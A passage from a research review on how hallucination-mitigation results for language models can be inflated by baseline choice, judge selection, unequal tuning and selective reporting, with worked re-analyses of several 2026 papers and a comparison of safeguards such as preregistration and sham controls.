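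Yona and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the model answers but states its confidence, and only confident errors count as hallucinations. This keeps more correct answers but could reward a model for hedging everything, so they also require the stated confidence to match how consistently the model gives the same answer.

### Separate groups in a multiverse

Scores that weigh omissions differently measure different things, even if each score is defensible. Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice to run separate analyses therefore applies to them.

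Across the 18 CHAIR comparisons, the median fix improved the per-sentence error score by 2.7 points but lowered recall by about 1.8 points and F1 by 0.7. CHAIR has two error scores, so a multiverse analysis that pooled both with recall would favor cautious fixes, because two of the three scores reward saying less.

A re-test should instead plot one specification curve for errors, one for recall or informativeness, and one for each combined score. If the re-test uses a penalty *k*, the team should choose a few values, such as 1, 4 and 9, before seeing the results and plot a separate curve for each. Prompts, judges and image samples can then vary within each curve. If a fix raises the score at *k* = 9 but lowers it at *k* = 1, the team can report which users it would help.

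## Evidence on selective reporting, and safeguards against it

A wide spread of gains can't show that authors picked a flattering specification. Evidence of selection has to come from other sources, such as which runs a team left out, how much it tuned each side of the comparison, or where it got its settings.

### Deliberate selection, unequal tuning and habit

Deliberate selection of the best specification is hard to document because unreported runs usually leave no trace. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) describes more than 40 practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a result, from contaminated test data to weak baselines. The list shows what researchers can do, and sometimes what particular papers did, but not how common each practice is. There appears to be no direct evidence of deliberate selection in research on hallucination mitigation.

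Unequal tuning can occur without any intent to mislead. Huang's *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 116 works and classified 44 core studies by how much preparation their methods needed. None of the 44 trained the underlying model or an add-on predictor, but 12 used example data to estimate statistics, set a threshold or choose settings. Huang puts DoLa in this group, whereas an untuned greedy baseline gets no comparable adjustment.

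Habit is the best documented of these causes because papers usually name their baseline. Much of VCD's apparent gain, for example, came from comparing it with direct sampling, and some later code kept sampling as its default. Bendre and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any inference-time method with greedy decoding before accepting its reported gain. Inherited settings can be sound, so copying them is not a fault in itself.

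### Few benchmark papers report uncertainty

Selective reporting is easier to do and harder to notice when papers leave out error bars. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified a language model benchmark. They filtered 46,114 articles from six major conferences by keyword and with an AI screen, then had 29 experts assess the rest. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

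The review also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their questions only from easily obtained data, and 17.1% used a judge model for at least some of the scoring. These shares are approximate, since two reviewers who separately coded 46 of the papers had an average agreement of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is evidence that authors could report selectively, not that they did, since a paper without error bars may still report every result its authors obtained. The review also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and reporting may be better or worse in papers that propose fixes.

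### What two recent papers disclose

Two papers from August and September 2026 illustrate what developers of hallucination fixes now report, but they can't support an estimate for the field.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes DESCAPE, a modified beam search for text models. A small trained add-on estimates how much each candidate token depends on a block of middle layers. DESCAPE penalizes tokens with unusually high estimates and rewards those with moderate ones. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes TTH, which uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check candidate object words as the vision-language model writes a caption.

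| Item | DESCAPE (Ryu and colleagues) | TTH (Tamjidi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | Greedy and beam search | Greedy and beam search |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | None for CHAIR; GPT-4V for a set of 60 questions |
| Judge prompt | TruthfulQA's official prompts | Described as scoring accuracy and detail from 1 to 10 |
| Subset | 100-item samples for the component tests | 500 random images per seed |
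| Seeds | Two runs of one setup in a pilot | Three |
| Intervals | None in the main results | A ± value for each CHAIR score, none for the judge's scores |
| Where the team tested settings | TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1, also used for the main results | CHAIR with LLaVA-1.5, also used for the main results |

Both papers avoid the sampling baseline. The DESCAPE paper also shows how a team can report all its results and still draw attention to the best ones. Its main table compares DESCAPE with greedy decoding on ten scores for each of three models, which makes 30 comparisons. DESCAPE raised 24 of the scores and lowered six, with a median gain of 1.35 points. The discussion of these results gives figures for two of them, an 8.3-point rise in informativeness and a score of 67.2 on FActScore, which measures the share of supported facts in biographies. These two results show the largest gains of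 the 30, both with Llama-3.1. On the other two models, FActScore rose by 0.9 and 0.1 points.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge weaker results on short-answer questions, and in their abstract they claim improvements only "in multiple settings". The table shows every loss, but readers who remember only the highlighted figures will overestimate the typical gain.

Because DESCAPE is a form of beam search, comparing it with ordinary beam search is a better test of what its scoring adds than comparing it with greedy decoding. Against beam search, the median gain falls to 0.45 points, with 19 improvements, nine losses and two ties. The ten scores measure different things, so these medians are only a rough summary. On TruthfulQA's combined score, the gain on Llama-3.1 is 4.1 points over greedy decoding and 3.6 over beam search. On the other two models, it is 1.8 and 2.5 points over greedy decoding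 but only 0.8 and 0.7 over beam search.

In the pilot, two independent runs of the full method on 100-question samples of TruthfulQA scored 52.8 and 48.2, which gives some idea of the noise. The 4.6-point difference is larger than the main gain on Llama-3.1. If it came from independent noise on each question, it would shrink to about 1.6 points on all 817 questions. The gain on Llama-3.1 could then still be real, but gains of less than a point over beam search would be hard to tell from noise.

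The choice of run also affects whether adding the bonus appears to help. A version with only the penalty scored 51.6, while the full method scored 52.8 in one run and 48.2 in the other. The paper uses the higher run for this comparison and concludes that the full method is consistently best. There may be an innocent reason for this choice, such as the compared versions having been run together, and the caption states that the two runs used the same configuration.

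The TTH team seems to have compared different numbers of candidate words on the same images it used for the final score. In that comparison, ten candidates gave the lowest error, a per-sentence CHAIR score of 14.27, which is exactly the headline result. With 50 candidates the score was 16.02. TTH beats greedy decoding (20.40) with either setting, by 6.1 or 4.4 points. But it beats Nullu, the strongest rival in the paper, by 0.9 points with ten candidates and loses to it by 0.8 with 50. Tuning on the test images would therefore seriously weaken the claim that TTH is the best method, but have little effect on the claim that it helps.

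The paper's speed comparison also seems to combine two specifications. It pairs TTH's speed, measured with greedy search, with a score of 14.27 that appears to come from a search with three beams.

In re-tests of VCD, one team's greedy baseline had a CHAIR score of 21.6 and another's had 50.0. The 50.0 came from LLaVA-1.5, but Tamjidi and colleagues got 20.4 with the same model, so a gap this large can arise without a difference in models. Their setup section gives neither the captioning prompt nor a token limit, so the cause remains unclear.

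### Wrong conclusions from text annotation

In text annotation, researchers have measured how often a choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. Social scientists use language models to label texts, for instance marking each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether two groups of texts differ. A judge model does similar work when it labels answers written with and without a fix.

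In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts from 37 annotation tasks in published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted an error when the result from model labels disagreed with the result from human labels about whether a difference was significant, or about its direction. They call such errors "LLM hacking" even when the researcher did not intend to mislead.

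Their overall measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false-positive rate + rate of missed effects + rate of reversed effects)/2

For GPT-4o, the best model, this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%)/2, or about 31%, and for the worst, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it is 50%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 26.3% is about five times the 5% that the significance threshold should allow. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time, so the models' errors must differ systematically between the groups. Some of the "false" positives may be real differences that the human-labeled sample missed, since Baumann and colleagues treated the test on human labels as the truth.

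They also calculated that a dishonest researcher with free choice among all the models and prompts could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse 68.3% of them. With only the seven best models, the first two figures fell to 69.7% and 68.1%.

A search this wide would often find a false positive even if the labels gave each configuration only the nominal 5% false-positive rate. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 configurations, and if their errors were independent, at least one would give a false positive 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%, of the time. The success of a deliberate search is therefore less surprising than the 26% false-positive rate without one.

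Results near the 0.05 threshold were especially unreliable, with a false-positive rate approaching 70%. Accurate labels helped on average, but some tasks with label F1 scores above 93 still had a risk above 50%. Whether the prompt contained examples, and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. That analysis did not examine individual wordings, so it doesn't show that rewording a prompt is harmless.

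These rates should not be applied to hallucination fixes, because a test of a fix compares answers to the same questions. This removes some differences between the groups, although a change in answer style can still bias the judge.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting data. It works poorly for language models because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately first and register the most favorable version afterward. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the researcher develop the procedure on current models, then register it with exact rules for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released after registration counts.

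They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, though presumably none were. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries, where the later day was lower about half the time. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

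On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. The team also preregistered its own experiment, in which six of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model before registration failed on the first model after it. In further analyses, at least 60% of hacks failed even when the researcher chose the configuration strategically, and at least 50% failed when only one company's models qualified.

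The diary result is weaker than it looks, because a result counted as a hack if the model picked the later day at least 53 times out of 100. A model choosing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so chance alone would "block" about 69% of hacks. The paper's table shows a similar rate, with 44 of 184 valid results (24%) across all models and configurations counting as hacks. A configuration that had just hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, so past success predicted almost nothing. Thomas and colleagues note that for statistical significance, a model would have to pick the later day about 59% of the time, and only two of the 184 results reached that level.

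In the peer reviews, only 12% of all results were hacks, but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model. Some configurations therefore had a real bias that more than one model shared and that switching to a new model doesn't remove.

The protocol is meant to catch lucky results that disappear on a new model, so these calculations don't count against it. They do suggest that any fresh, precommitted test would give much of the same protection, and that some false results will still pass. The protocol did not noticeably reduce the ability to detect real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

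The wait is short for commercial chat models, with a median of about 10 days. It would probably be longer for most decoding fixes, which need a model with downloadable weights. The settings also may not transfer. Ryu and colleagues chose layers 12 to 18 for two of their models and 20 to 26 for the third, so a plan for DESCAPE would have to register how to choose the layers instead of the layers themselves. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the original gain may have been inflated, or it may have been real but limited to earlier models, as part of DoLa's was.

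Preregistration doesn't prevent a team from using a poor baseline, because the team can register a sampling baseline as easily as a greedy one. It also doesn't make measurements reliable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a preregistered evaluation with language models that failed on reliability. Its checklist includes measuring the variation between repeated runs in a pilot before fixing the plan, and recording which model version answered. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows that such precautions are practical. Its software stopped if a provider returned a different model version, and judges from two companies graded every stage against criteria registered before the team generated any data.

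Thomas and colleagues argue that a multiverse analysis is not a sufficient safeguard because researchers can also choose which specifications to include. This objection holds if researchers choose them after seeing the results. Registering all the specifications in advance and reporting the result of each would address it, and Baumann and colleagues recommend much the same for annotation.

### Comparing the safeguards

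Each safeguard deals with a different source of inflation.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistering for the next model | Choosing a specification after seeing results | A wait, and tuning on the new model | 49 of 67 hacks failed in text classification; not tested on fixes |
| Releasing raw outputs | A favorable judge, metric or subset | Little for the authors; others pay for re-scoring | In one re-scoring of a fix, the overall gain nearly vanished |
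| Several judges | One judge's peculiarities | A full set of grades per judge | For detectors, four judges roughly halved the spread due to the judge |
| Human-graded sample | Errors that favor one system | Human time | In annotation, far fewer false positives |
| Equal tuning budgets | A well-tuned fix against a default baseline | As many baseline runs as runs of the fix | No direct measurement for fixes |
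| Sham controls | Crediting the fix with a gain that a trivial change produces | A few extra runs | Shams matched or beat several contrastive methods |

Releasing raw outputs lets others check whether researchers chose a favorable judge, though it doesn't prevent that choice. In an extension of Sun's study, three judges re-scored stored answers. The chain-of-thought answers were missing, so the study's largest gains still depend on the original judge's scores alone. Saving those few thousand short answers would have taken almost no storage. However, stored answers can't show what would have happened with another prompt or baseline.

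Human grades can reveal a bias that several judges share. In the annotation study, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers simply combined human and model labels. Statistical corrections that use human labels to adjust the model labels also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A team with a small human-graded sample may therefore have to accept a higher risk of missing real gains in order to avoid reporting false ones.

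The case for equal tuning budgets is mostly arithmetic. As calculated earlier, picking the best of 20 equally good settings raises the expected score by 1.87*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of each setting's independent error. If a team also tries 20 settings of the baseline, the expected gain of a useless fix is

1.87*s* − 1.87*s* = 0

Both scores are still too high, so the team should report results on questions it did not use for tuning. The inflation cancels out only if the two sets of settings are equally noisy. Twenty small changes to the temperature may give nearly identical answers while 20 versions of a steering method vary a lot, in which case picking the best of each would still favor the steering method.

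Counting settings is not enough if some take more compute to run than others. Huang recommends reporting the resources used in preparation separately from those used in operation, disclosing extra model calls and generated tokens, and, where possible, comparing methods at equal speed or at an equal share of questions answered. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, self-critique took 7.2 times as long per token as greedy decoding, while DESCAPE took 1.1 times as long. A fair baseline for self-critique might therefore be one that is allowed several attempts.

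Sham controls are the only safeguard in the table whose effect researchers have measured on several published fixes, and they need no new data or human grading. They work only if the sham imitates the side effect that could raise the score. Pushing a model's answers toward "Yes" is a good control for a yes/no test of image recognition, but it wouldn't help test a fix that scores better by shortening captions.
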